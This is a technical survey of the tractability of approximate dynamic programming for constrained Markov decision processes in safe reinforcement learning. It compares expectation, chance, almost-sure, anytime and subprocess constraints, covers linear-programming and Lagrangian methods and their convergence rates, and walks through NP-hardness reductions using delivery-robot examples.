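# Approximate dynamic programming for policy optimisation under safety constraints: what is known about tractability

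## Constrained decision problems, dynamic programming and the meaning of "tractable"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning seeks the policy (rule for choosing actions) with the highest reward among those that keep some measure of harm within a limit. Harm can be anything that adds up, such as battery charge used or collisions with pedestrians. The classical method for these problems is dynamic programming, which solves a many-step problem backwards from its end. Approximate dynamic programming (ADP) is a family of faster, approximate methods for problems on which dynamic programming takes too long. How well these methods work depends heavily on how the designer formulates the limit.

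### A robot with two deliveries

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions.

For example, a delivery robot might leave its depot with time for two deliveries. A parcel for the hill district pays 10 and a parcel for the flat district pays 7. The best second job pays 4 if the robot is then in the hill district and 8 if it is in the flat one. After a first drop in the hill district, there is a one-in-five chance that a diversion sends the robot down into the flat district. The states are the depot and the two districts, the actions are the jobs, and the chance of a diversion is a transition probability.

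The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it. Dynamic programming finds the best value by starting at the last step, where nothing lies ahead. Standing in the hill district is then worth 4, and standing in the flat district is worth 8. One step earlier, hill first yields 10 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 14.8, while flat first yields 7 + 8 = 15. So the robot should start with the job that pays less. In general, if Vₜ(s) is the best expected reward obtainable from state s at step t onward, then

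Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

where r is the reward, p is the transition probability and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman recursion, and its appeal is thrift. With 20 places, 4 actions and 10 steps there are 4²⁰⁰ plans that fix one action for each place at each step, a number with 121 digits. The recursion fills in a table of 200 values instead. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the work for one sweep through the table at the order of the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Here that comes to 1,600 operations a sweep, and 16,000 for the whole shift.

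Many papers drop the fixed last step and let the process run forever, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With no last step to work back from, the usual procedure starts from a guess of the values and applies the recursion repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the error by at most γ, so convergence is very slow when γ is close to 1, as Rawat and Rust point out. The error bound halves in about 7 passes at γ = 0.9 and about 69 at γ = 0.99.

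### Adding a budget

Suppose the robot now has a battery that holds 10 units of charge. (*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a similar example, an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out.) Every action now has a cost, the charge it uses, as well as a reward. An MDP with costs and a limit on them is a constrained MDP, or CMDP, and the limit is the budget, B. Costs can also represent danger. In *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), an industrial controller's action has a high cost if it takes the temperature into an unsafe zone, and little or none otherwise.

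McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general problem this form:

maximise V(π) over policies π in Π, subject to C(π) ≤ B.

V(π) is the expected reward of the policy, and C(π) is the summary of its costs that the designer wants to limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. Π is the class of policies that the designer will accept. A deterministic policy never randomises. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Shrinking the class can lower the best value but cannot raise it. There can still be good reasons to shrink it. For example, McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, objects to a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

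Most of the difficulty comes from C. Suppose the robot's policy uses 6 units of charge on nine days out of ten and 15 on the tenth, when a closed bridge forces a detour. The average is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.9 units, which is under 10, so the policy satisfies a limit on expected cost but still strands the robot one day in ten. In this sense the standard CMDP gives only statistical guarantees of safety, as the process-engineering survey warns. A chance constraint instead caps how often such days occur, so this policy passes if the designer tolerates a 10 per cent failure rate but not if the designer tolerates only 5 per cent. An almost-sure constraint rules the policy out.

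Charging stations complicate the budget constraint. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) treats refuelling as a negative cost. A route that uses 12 units and then takes on 5 ends the day with a net use of 7, which is within the budget, but the robot runs out of charge before it reaches the charger. In the paper's words, "a car cannot run on expected or future gas", so its anytime constraint applies the budget at every step and excludes such a route.

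*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) limits the expected future cost after every history that can occur, because a guarantee that holds on average from the depot may be inadequate once the robot has reached a narrow passage full of people. If the robot meets the closed bridge with an expected future cost of 13 units, and the limit there is 10, the policy fails, even though its average cost from the depot is still 6.9.

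In the table, cₜ is the cost at step t, K(t) is the total cost through step t, H is the last step, E is an expected value and P is a probability. The failure rate the designer tolerates is δ, and θ(s) is the limit for state s.

| Constraint | Formula | Safety reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | E[K(H)] ≤ B | The average run stays within budget; single runs may not. |
| Chance | P[K(H) > B] ≤ δ | At most a fraction δ of runs end over budget, by any amount. |
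| Almost-sure | P[K(H) ≤ B] = 1 | No run ends over budget. |
| Anytime | P[K(t) ≤ B for every t from 1 to H] = 1 | No run is over budget at any step. |
| Subprocess | E[cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜ₊₂ + … given h] ≤ θ(s), for every history h that can occur and ends in state s at step t | Whatever has happened so far, the average cost still to come is within the limit for the present state. |

A policy that satisfies the anytime constraint also satisfies the almost-sure, chance and expectation constraints with the same budget, but the converses do not hold. Chance and expectation constraints do not imply each other. For example, a policy that costs nothing on 96 days in 100 and 1,000 units on the other four has a failure rate under 5 per cent but an average cost of 40. A designer can tighten an expectation limit until it implies a limit on probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*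 (2026) observes this for the probability of leaving a safe set, while noting that the two formulations are not equivalent. When costs are never negative, the chance of using 10 units or more is at most the average divided by 10 (Markov's inequality). To guarantee the robot a 5 per cent failure rate by this argument, the average would have to stay below half a unit, which would hardly let it leave the depot.

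The subprocess constraint does not fit into this ordering, because it does not count the charge the robot has already used. A robot that has used 9 units and is expected to need 8 more satisfies a limit of 10, and then runs out of charge. The designer can fix this by including the remaining charge in the state and setting lower limits where charge is low, though the constraint still limits only average use.

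*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the almost-sure constraint with discounted costs. That may suit harms that matter less the later they come, but it does not suit a limit on battery use. At γ = 0.9, a robot that uses one unit of charge at each of 12 steps has a discounted cost of about 7.2. This is within a budget of 10, even though the robot needs more charge than a 10-unit battery holds.

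None of these limits fits directly into the Bellman recursion above, because whether an action keeps within a limit can depend on how much of it has already been used or on what happens along other branches. Linear programming can handle limits on expected values when policies may randomise.

### When the table gets too big

One fix is to add the charge level to the state. Twenty places and 11 charge levels make 220 states, which is still manageable. Anything else the robot might need to track can be added the same way, but each addition multiplies the number of states. Recording which of 30 parcels are still on board multiplies it by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

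The recursion's running time is polynomial in the number of states (it grows like a fixed power of that number), but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe the situation. A grid of N points for each of d variables has Nᵈ states. *Platelet Inventory Management with Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2023) describes a fairly modest real case. Four stock counts, each running from 0 to 20, and a time index with seven values give 7 × 21⁴ = 1,361,367 states, and the standard algorithm has to compute and store a value for each of them in every iteration. A fifth such count would bring the total to about 28.6 million.

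Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. Better programming does not remove it in general. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 result by Chow and Tsitsiklis that, for MDPs with continuous variables, the worst-case work of any algorithm grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(2n + m), where ε is the permitted error, n is the number of state variables and m is the number of action variables. With three state variables and one action variable, the exponent is 7, so halving the error multiplies this minimum by 128. The bound may not apply to problems with special structure, and much of the literature is a search for such structure.

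Approximate dynamic programming is the usual response, but the name covers three different techniques. In some papers it means rounding. Charge is continuous, but a table with an entry at every half unit from 0 to 10 has only 21 rows and loses little accuracy. McMahan rounds a target for the reward still to come in the 2024 paper, and a budget in the 2025 one. Rounding budgets up keeps every plan that is within budget but may admit plans that slightly exceed it. Halman and Nannicini (2018), in *Toward breaking the curse of dimensionality*, use an uneven grid, placing points so that the function grows by roughly a fixed factor from one point to the next. If a well-behaved function of one variable takes values from 1 to a million, a factor of 1.1 requires about 145 points. Aggregation is a closely related technique that groups states. In the simplest version that *An Error Bound for Aggregation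 in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) covers, every state in a group gets the same value.

Elsewhere the term means fitting a formula. The platelet study replaces its table with a weighted sum of a few chosen functions of the stock levels, so the computer stores the weights instead of the million-odd values. A neural network can also replace the table. The loss of accuracy depends on how well the chosen family of functions can match the true values, which nobody knows in advance.

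The third technique is to estimate values from samples. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Neural Networks in Linear Discrete Action Spaces* (2019) describes drawing some next states at random and observing what follows, instead of summing over all possible next states. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, works this way and needs no transition probabilities. Suppose the robot's current estimate for "hill first" is 12. It makes the trip, earns 10, and ends in the hill district, where the best continuation is worth 4. The sampled value is therefore 14, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 12 to 14, to 12.2.

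Practical systems often combine fitting and sampling, but the guarantees vary a lot with the technique. Halman and Nannicini complain that most work labelled ADP proves only eventual convergence to the best function in a chosen family, and that function may still be poor. Their own rounding method reaches any accuracy the user chooses in polynomial time, but only for problems with a scalar state, convex costs and a few further restrictions.

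### Four things to measure, and the vocabulary of hardness

"Tractable" can refer to running time, memory, data or the quality of the answer, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Complexity theory studies running time more than any other measure, and by convention it counts an algorithm as efficient if its running time is polynomial in the length of the input when written out. A budget of a million small units of charge takes only 20 binary digits to write down, but a table with a row for each unit has a million rows. An algorithm is pseudo-polynomial if its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in their written length. Such an algorithm can be impractically slow when budgets are large or very precise.

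A history-dependent policy can be too large to store as a table. A robot with 5 places and 3 actions has 15²⁰ possible histories over 20 steps, or about 3 × 10²³, and no computer can store an action for each. Gan and Mandal instead represent a policy as a procedure that computes what to do for any given history.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the robot needs data, and it must drive the hill road to learn how often the diversion occurs. Estimating a one-in-five frequency to within two percentage points at 95 per cent confidence takes roughly 1,500 trips, some of which may break the limit the designer cares about. Theorems that assume a known model do not account for these trips or violations.

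That leaves quality, which in a constrained problem means how much reward the policy gives up and how far it exceeds the limit. Approximation is needed because exact answers are often infeasible to compute. *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) describes P as the class of problems a computer can solve easily and NP as the class whose solutions are easy to check once found, as with a Sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. A well-known example is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most rewarding set of parcels that stays under a weight limit, when the parcels have different rewards and weights. Thirty parcels allow about a billion sets, and sixty allow about 10¹⁸. McMahan and Zhu show that anytime-constrained problems contain the knapsack problem, and most of the other constraints in the table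 are similarly hard for deterministic policies.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so many individual instances may be easy. No polynomial-time method is known for any NP-hard problem, but NP-hardness alone does not prove that none exists, because whether P equals NP is unproved. That question was still open when NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* described a machine-written proof about a related but separate question. NP-hardness also does not determine exactly how slow the best method must be. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* relays a claim that an AI system found an unexpectedly fast, though still not polynomial, method for one famous NP-hard problem, but the account is second-hand and experts were still reviewing the claim, so it deserves little weight.

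An NP-hard problem may still be easy to solve approximately. A polynomial-time approximation scheme, as Halman and Nannicini define it, takes any error level ε and returns a solution whose objective value is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If the time is also polynomial in 1/ε, the scheme is fully polynomial, or an FPTAS. For an input of size 100, a scheme that takes 100 to the power 1/ε steps needs 10,000 steps for an error of one half and 10²⁰ for an error of one tenth. A fully polynomial scheme that takes 100²/ε steps needs 100,000 for an error of one tenth. For problems that maximise reward, the scheme returns a solution within ε of the best value, either as a fraction of that value or as an absolute amount.

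McMahan's FPTAS for constrained problems approximates only the reward, and its policy stays within the budget B. A bicriteria approximation may also exceed the budget. McMahan defines an (α, β) approximation as a policy whose value is at least the best feasible value minus α and whose cost is at most B + β. A (0, ε) approximation therefore achieves at least the best feasible value, and can do better because its cost may exceed B by up to ε.

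Whether that overspend is small depends on the constraint. For the robot's average charge, an ε of 0.05 is trivial. For a chance constraint, the same theory relaxes both the budget and the failure rate, so a robot with δ = 0.05 could exceed 10.05 units on one day in ten, double the rate the designer agreed to. Planning with a smaller budget can keep the overspend within the real one, but it can also sacrifice a lot of value. If the only worthwhile trip needs exactly 10 units, a robot that plans with 9.95 stays at home. McMahan and Zhu prove that under anytime constraints the best value can drop sharply after a tiny cut in the budget.

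## Exact theory: why limits on expected cost can be handled by linear programming

The Bellman recursion assumes that once the robot is in a state, the best way to continue does not depend on what could have happened instead. This holds when the robot only collects reward, but it fails when the robot must also keep its average cost within a limit. The standard remedy is to solve for the whole policy at once rather than work backwards.

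### How another branch changes the best action

Suppose a coin toss at the depot decides whether the robot goes north or south. The north has only one job. In the south, the robot can take a fast road, which earns 10 and uses 8 units of charge, or a slow road, which earns 6 and uses 2. The robot may use at most 6 units of charge per run on average.

If the northern job uses 4 units, the robot should take the fast road in the south, because the average is then 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. If the northern job uses 10, the fast road would raise the average to 9, so the robot has to take the slow one. If it uses 8, the best policy is to take the fast road with probability 1/3. The right choice in the south therefore depends on the cost of a job that the robot, once in the south, will never do. Backward induction computes the entry for "south" without using the entry for "north", so it cannot determine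 the right choice. McMahan describes the problem as circular, because the value of a decision can depend on the costs of earlier decisions and of decisions on parallel branches, which means that a single backward pass is not enough.

The usual citation for this failure is Haviv (1996), *On constrained Markov decision processes*. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces its example. A process runs forever and may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time, on average, in bad states. With probability one half it enters a region where it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states under any policy. Otherwise it reaches a state y with two actions. Action a leads to a region that gives a reward of 10 a step. Action b leads to one that gives 20 a step, with 10 per cent of the time in bad states. If the process starts at y, b is the better choice,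 since 10 per cent is within the limit. But a policy chosen at the beginning cannot plan on b, because the average would be 15 per cent. The best policy from the beginning is therefore no longer the best under the same limit once the process reaches y.

Chong and colleagues reply that a different limit applies at y. The unavoidable bad region uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. That leaves 2.5 points for a branch that occurs half the time, which amounts to a limit of 5 per cent at y. Under that limit, a is the best action. They prove a general version of this, so a form of Bellman's principle still holds. The result helps little with computation, because the adjusted limit depends on what the optimal policy does on all the other branches.

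The adjusted limit can also be absurd. In their own lottery example, a person wants to be broke at most 30 per cent of the time on average, and a prudent life without a lottery win means being broke 20 per cent of the time. The 10 points left unused in the likely branch become available in the unlikely one. If the chance of winning is one in a hundred, the limit after a win is 30 + 99 × 10 = 1,020 per cent, so the winner can squander everything. A limit on average cost permits reckless behaviour in any branch that is rare enough, which is a serious objection to using it for safety and part of the case for the subprocess constraint.

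Haviv's preferred fix is to require every run to meet the limit. No policy can do this in his own example, because half of all runs end in the region with 20 per cent bad states.

### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

The exact method for expected costs changes the unknowns. Instead of asking what to do in each state, it asks how often the robot should be in each state and take each action. With discounting, this occupancy measure is

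μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, where a visit now counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, and so on. Expected reward is the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. Both are linear in μ but not in the policy, because the chance of reaching a state depends on the product of the probabilities of the choices made on the way there.

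Not every table of numbers is a possible set of visits, since the robot cannot be in the hill district more often than it arrives there. If ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, the visits must satisfy a flow equation for every state s′:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a),

where the last sum runs over all s and a. The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. The whole problem is now to maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) subject to the flow equations, the cost limit Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ B, and μ(s, a) ≥ 0. This is a linear programme. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, write it out in this form and credit it to Eitan Altman, whose 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference.

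A solution gives a policy by simple division:

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ μ(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′.

This policy produces the visits μ because its own visits also satisfy the flow equations, which have only one solution when the action probabilities are fixed and γ is below 1. (In a state with no visits, the policy can take any action.) The flow equations also hold for policies that use the whole history, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. So for every history-dependent policy there is a stationary one with the same expected reward and cost.

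In the two-branch example, with a northern job that uses 8 units, let x be the frequency of the fast road and y the frequency of the slow road. The coin toss gives x + y = 0.5. The cost limit is 4 + 8x + 2y ≤ 6, and the southern reward is 10x + 6y. The best solution is x = 1/6 and y = 1/3. Dividing x by 1/2 gives the one-in-three lottery from before.

The linear programme has one variable for each state-action pair, one equation for each state, and one row for each cost limit. With 20 places and 4 actions, that means 80 variables and 20 flow equations, and a second limit adds one more row. A ten-step shift needs a separate copy of the variables for each step, which brings the total to 800. Standard algorithms solve linear programmes in time polynomial in the length of the written input. The size of the budget hardly affects the solving time, because it enters as a single number in one row.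 But the programme grows with the number of states, so the curse of dimensionality applies to this method as much as to the Bellman table.

The resulting optimal policy may need to randomise, though usually not much. A linear programme has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of rows. Every visited state needs at least one non-zero variable, so one cost limit allows at most one extra, and the robot randomises in at most one state. It might return to that state many times, however, and randomise on each visit. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) shows that there are also optimal policies that randomise only a limited amount along any run, with the limit depending on the number of constraints. If the designer forbids randomisation, the problem becomes NP-hard.

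### Putting a price on cost

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, conclude from the failure of Bellman's principle that nobody can develop algorithms in the style of dynamic programming for CMDPs. That is too strong. The Lagrangian method brings dynamic programming back by replacing the limit with a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of cost. The score of a policy becomes

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ (C(π) − B).

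For a fixed multiplier λ, the term λB is constant, so the problem is an ordinary MDP with reward r(s, a) − λc(s, a), which the Bellman recursion can solve.

In the two-branch example, the fast road earns 4 more than the slow road and uses 6 more units of charge, so the two are equally good at a price of 2/3 per unit. A robot in the south can compare its roads without any information about the north, because the price reflects how scarce charge is overall. If the northern job used only 3 units, the limit would not bind, the price would be zero, and the robot would always take the fast road.

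For any λ, the highest score is at least the best feasible value, because a feasible policy has C(π) ≤ B and the λ term can only add to its score. Strong duality means that the two are equal for some λ. For the plain problem, this is ordinary linear programming duality. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a variant that rewards randomness, by rewriting the problem in terms of occupancy measures. The argument requires every randomised policy to be available, so it can fail when the policy has to come from a restricted family such as a neural network.

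Their proof assumes that some policy stays strictly inside the limit, by a margin ζ (Slater's condition). At the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ, no policy's value plus λ times its margin exceeds V*, the best feasible value. The strictly safe policy's value plus λζ is therefore at most V*, so λ is at most the gap between V* and that policy's value, divided by ζ. If the gap is 10 and ζ is 0.5, λ is at most 20. If ζ is 0.01, λ could be as high as 1,000, and searching such a wide range is slower.

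The Lagrange multiplier is also the rate at which the best value grows with the limit. In the two-branch example, raising the limit from 6 to 6.3 adds 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 to the value. When the limit is on expected cost and there is a reasonable safety margin, a designer can therefore plan with a slightly lower limit and lose only a little reward. Under anytime constraints, the loss may be large.

### The mix that a price cannot find

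Knowing the optimal Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of cost, may not be enough to determine the optimal policy. Consider a one-step problem in which action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.5. The optimal multiplier is 1, which gives both actions a penalised reward of 0 and so does not determine how often to choose each. Choosing A with probability p gives expected reward p and expected cost p, so the optimal policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 and has value 0.5. The best deterministic policy that meets the limit is B, with value 0.

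If each unit of cost is penalised by λ, A scores 1 − λ and B scores 0, leaving aside the constant 0.5λ. A scores higher when λ is below 1, and B scores higher when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 they tie, as does every mixture of them, and the highest score with the constant included is 0.5, which is the correct value. But at any λ, a solver that returns one action will return either A, which uses twice the budget, or B, which yields no reward, and never the mixture.

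The usual way to search for the Lagrange multiplier makes this worse. After each round, the algorithm raises the multiplier if the current policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it if the policy is under the limit. With a starting value of 0.75 and a step size of 0.2, the multiplier moves by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 each round. It rises to 0.85, 0.95 and 1.05, then alternates between 0.95 and 1.05 forever, so the policy alternates between A and B. A smaller step size makes the multiplier swing less, but the policy still switches completely from one action to the other.

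Gradual policy updates do not fix this. If the Lagrange multiplier starts too low, the probability of A builds up and takes time to fall after the multiplier has passed the right level. By then the multiplier is too high, and the same thing happens in reverse. Lu and colleagues demonstrate this on a one-step problem much like the one above, where the best policy chooses the two actions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. They ran a well-known method from 2020 that alternates small updates to the policy and the multiplier, and it kept oscillating throughout 1,000 rounds.

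Averaging over past policies corrects the expected cost and reward. If the policy alternates between A and B, picking one of the past policies at random gives an expected cost and an expected reward of 0.5 each. Most of the older convergence theorems are about this mixture policy, and guarantee that after enough rounds its reward is within ε of optimal and its constraint violation is at most ε.

A guarantee of this kind provides limited safety. The limit holds only on average over the random draw, as Lu and colleagues stress in both papers. If a company draws one policy for each robot and leaves it in place, half of its robots will use twice the budget on every run. The operator also has to store every policy from the search. When the model is small and known, the mixture can be replaced by a single stationary policy with the same expected reward and cost. One averages the occupancy measures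 of the past policies and recovers the new policy by division. (Averaging the action probabilities in each state does not work in general, because the policies visit the states with different frequencies.) This is usually impractical with a neural network and a huge state space, so practitioners tend to deploy the last policy and hope that the search ended on a good one.

### Making the last policy converge

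A good deal of recent work tries to prove something about that last policy. The main idea is to remove the tie. Lu and colleagues add a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. For any price there is then exactly one best policy, and it changes smoothly as the price changes. In the one-step problem, it chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − λ)/τ)).

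When the Lagrange multiplier is 1, the robot chooses A with probability exactly one half. With τ = 0.1 and the same starting multiplier of 0.75 and step size of 0.2, the multiplier now climbs to 0.83, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 in the first four rounds, and after ten rounds the robot chooses A with probability 0.501.

In general, the bonus pulls the policy away from the true optimum by an amount that grows with τ. An accurate answer therefore needs a small τ, but a small τ makes the policy react very sharply to the price again. At τ = 0.01, a step size of 0.2 overshoots just as before, and the search settles only if the step size is below 0.08. Smaller steps mean more rounds, which is why the proven rates get worse as the required accuracy rises.

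The other 2026 method, from the *Augmented Lagrangian* paper, keeps the Lagrange multiplier and adds a penalty on the square of the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit. In the one-step problem this also produces a mix of actions, because the penalty is very small for a slight excess but grows quickly. But the penalty squares an excess that depends on the policy's total expected cost, so it can't be split into a sum of separate costs for each action. The problem with a fixed multiplier is therefore no longer an ordinary MDP, and the algorithm has to solve it by repeated policy-gradient steps (small changes to the policy in the direction that improves the score).

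The table gives the number of such steps each method needs to reach a reward loss and constraint violation of order ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Method | Steps needed | Extra work if ε halves | Every state must be a possible start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, near-exact solution at each price | 1/ε² | 4 times | No |
| Entropy bonus, one policy step per price change | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times | No |
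| The same, from a good first policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | about 11 times | No |
| Squared penalty | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | Yes |

The last column matters in practice because a robot that always leaves from the same depot does not meet the condition. Among earlier methods for problems small enough to tabulate, Lu and colleagues list only one that has a stated rate and does not need the condition, a 2024 result by Müller and colleagues for problems with a fixed last step. Its rate is of order 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error multiplies the work by about a thousand.

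These are upper bounds, so they are more useful for comparing theorems than for comparing algorithms. They omit factors that grow as the discount factor approaches 1 or the safety margin shrinks, and the main theorems assume that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly. For policies built from a fixed set of features, the 1/ε³·⁵ rate holds only if the features can fit the relevant values to within about ε⁴, which is 0.0001 when ε = 0.1. The team also compared its method with five others on two toy problems with 21 and 25 states. Its method converged fastest and did not oscillate, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how it would perform on large problems.

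All of these methods end with a policy that still randomises. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) get a deterministic policy by training with random noise added to the actions or to the policy's parameters, then switching the noise off at the end. They prove that under certain conditions the final policy converges to the best deterministic one. They report that an earlier method for the same task needed a number of samples of order 1/ε¹⁸, so halving the error ε would multiply the number of samples by 262,144.

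This is compatible with the one-step example, where the best deterministic policy was worthless, because Montenegro and colleagues have continuous actions in mind. If the robot could run at any speed between 0 and 1, with reward and cost both equal to the speed, it could drive at 0.5 without flipping a coin. When the robot has only a short list of actions, there is often nothing halfway between A and B, and finding the best deterministic policy becomes a combinatorial problem. Montenegro and colleagues' proof also assumes gradient domination, which roughly means that a policy that small changes cannot improve is already close to the best. Lu and colleagues object that the rate in a 2024 version of this work depends on constants that may be unbounded.

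## Hardness proofs: which constrained problems have no known efficient exact solution

Linear programming can find the best policy under a limit on expected cost because the policy can randomise. If the designer forbids randomisation, or wants every run to stay within the limit, no known method is both exact and fast on every problem. The evidence for this difficulty comes from reductions, which quickly turn any instance of a known NP-hard problem into a constrained MDP whose best policy gives the answer to the original problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for such MDPs would therefore solve the original problem in polynomial time too.

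### Three jobs and one battery

The simplest reduction starts from the knapsack problem. Suppose the robot receives three job offers, one after another, and can take or skip each one. The jobs pay 6, 10 and 12 and use 1, 2 and 3 units of charge, and the battery holds 5. This is an MDP with one state, two actions and three steps, with rewards and costs that depend on the step.

There are eight possible plans. Taking all three jobs would earn 28, but it needs 6 units. The best feasible plan skips the first job and takes the other two, which earns 22 and uses all 5 units. An obvious shortcut is to take jobs in order of reward per unit of charge, which is 6, 5 and 4 for the three jobs. The robot then takes the first two and earns only 16, because the 2 units it has left are not enough for the third.

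A Lagrangian method fails in much the same way. With a penalty of 4.5 per unit of charge, the robot takes the first two jobs, and with any penalty below 4 it takes all three and exceeds its charge limit. No penalty makes it skip the first job and take the other two, because the first job gives the most reward per unit of charge.

McMahan and Zhu use this construction to prove that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions, and rewards and costs that are fixed whole numbers. Randomising does not help. If every run must stay within 5 units, each run of a randomised policy follows one of the seven plans that meet this limit, so the average reward cannot exceed 22. They prove the general case by showing that replacing each random choice with whichever of its possible actions has the highest value gives a deterministic policy that earns at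 least as much and never accumulates more cost than the original policy could.

Randomising does help when the limit is on expected cost. The robot can take the first two jobs and then the third with probability 2/3, for an expected cost of 5 and an expected reward of 24. This is the linear programming solution, and it matches the shortcut ranking except for the random choice about the third job.

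When policies must be deterministic, expected-cost constraints are no easier than the other criteria. The three-job problem has no randomness, so a deterministic policy's expected cost equals its actual cost. The same reduction therefore proves hardness for deterministic policies under expectation, chance, almost-sure and anytime constraints. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) adapts it to a chance constraint on discounted cost by dividing each job's reward and cost by the discount that will apply to them. At γ = 0.5, for example, the third job's cost of 3 is raised to 12, which discounts back to 3.

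Problems with chance constraints remain hard even when the policy may randomise. If the robot may exceed its budget on one run in ten, its best policy earns 28 on those runs and 22 on the rest, for an average of 22.6. An algorithm that computes this average could be used to recover the 22, which is the solution to the knapsack problem.

### Branches and round trips

The problem can be hard even if the robot never faces more than one job in a run. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) notes that with deterministic policies and a limit on expected cost, the problem is NP-hard even with only two steps. For example, suppose the first step sends the robot to one of three districts with equal probability, and each district has a different one of the three jobs. The expected cost is a third of the total cost of the jobs the robot plans to take. An expected-cost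 limit of 5/3 therefore limits that total to 5, which creates the same packing problem. An almost-sure limit would be easy to handle here, since the robot would only need to check whether the job in front of it fits.

The earliest of these hardness results for expected costs comes from *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000). Feinberg showed that the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a route through a network that visits every stop exactly once and returns to the start, is a special case of finding the best deterministic policy for a discounted MDP with constraints.

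In a simple version of the link, the states are the stops and the actions are the roads between them. A deterministic stationary policy always leaves a stop by the same road, so from the depot it either returns every k steps, for some fixed k, or never returns. The reward and the cost are both 1 at the depot and 0 elsewhere, so a policy that returns every k steps has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γᵏ). With four stops and γ = 0.9, that is 2.91 for a full tour, 3.69 for a loop of three stops and 5.26 for a loop of two. If the budget equals the total for a full tour, shorter loops exceed it, and a policy that never returns earns only 1. The robot can therefore earn 2.91 within budget only if a full tour exists.

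Linear programming does not solve the route problem because a randomised policy can often reach the same total without ever making a full tour, by returning early on some runs and late or never on others. *Hamiltonian Cycles and Subsets of Discounted Occupational Measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2020) describes full tours as particular corners of a region of possible occupancy measures. The difficulty is in distinguishing these corners from the others, which do not correspond to full tours.

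In this construction, the difference in discounted visits between a full tour and a loop that misses one stop shrinks as the network grows. With 100 stops and γ = 0.9, the difference is about 0.000003, and an algorithm with a larger error could not tell the two apart. So hardness of the exact optimum is compatible with fast approximation, and McMahan later found an FPTAS for deterministic policies under a single expectation constraint.

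### When even a feasible policy is hard to find

In the three-job problem the robot always has a feasible policy, because it can skip everything. Chance constraints can make skipping everything infeasible. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) proves that finding the policy with the highest probability of reaching a target total is NP-hard. Part of the difficulty is that the best action depends on the total so far, and the number of different totals can double at every step. For example, suppose the robot can do one more job, and must choose between one that always adds 6 to the total and one that adds 10 half the time. It should choose the first if it needs 6 more and the second if it needs 10 more.

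They also prove that the problem is NP-hard when the probability of reaching the target is a constraint instead of the objective. If the designer demands a 95 per cent chance of success, a feasible policy exists only if the highest achievable probability is at least 95 per cent, and that probability is hard to compute. As McMahan notes, even finding one feasible policy is therefore NP-hard with a single chance constraint.

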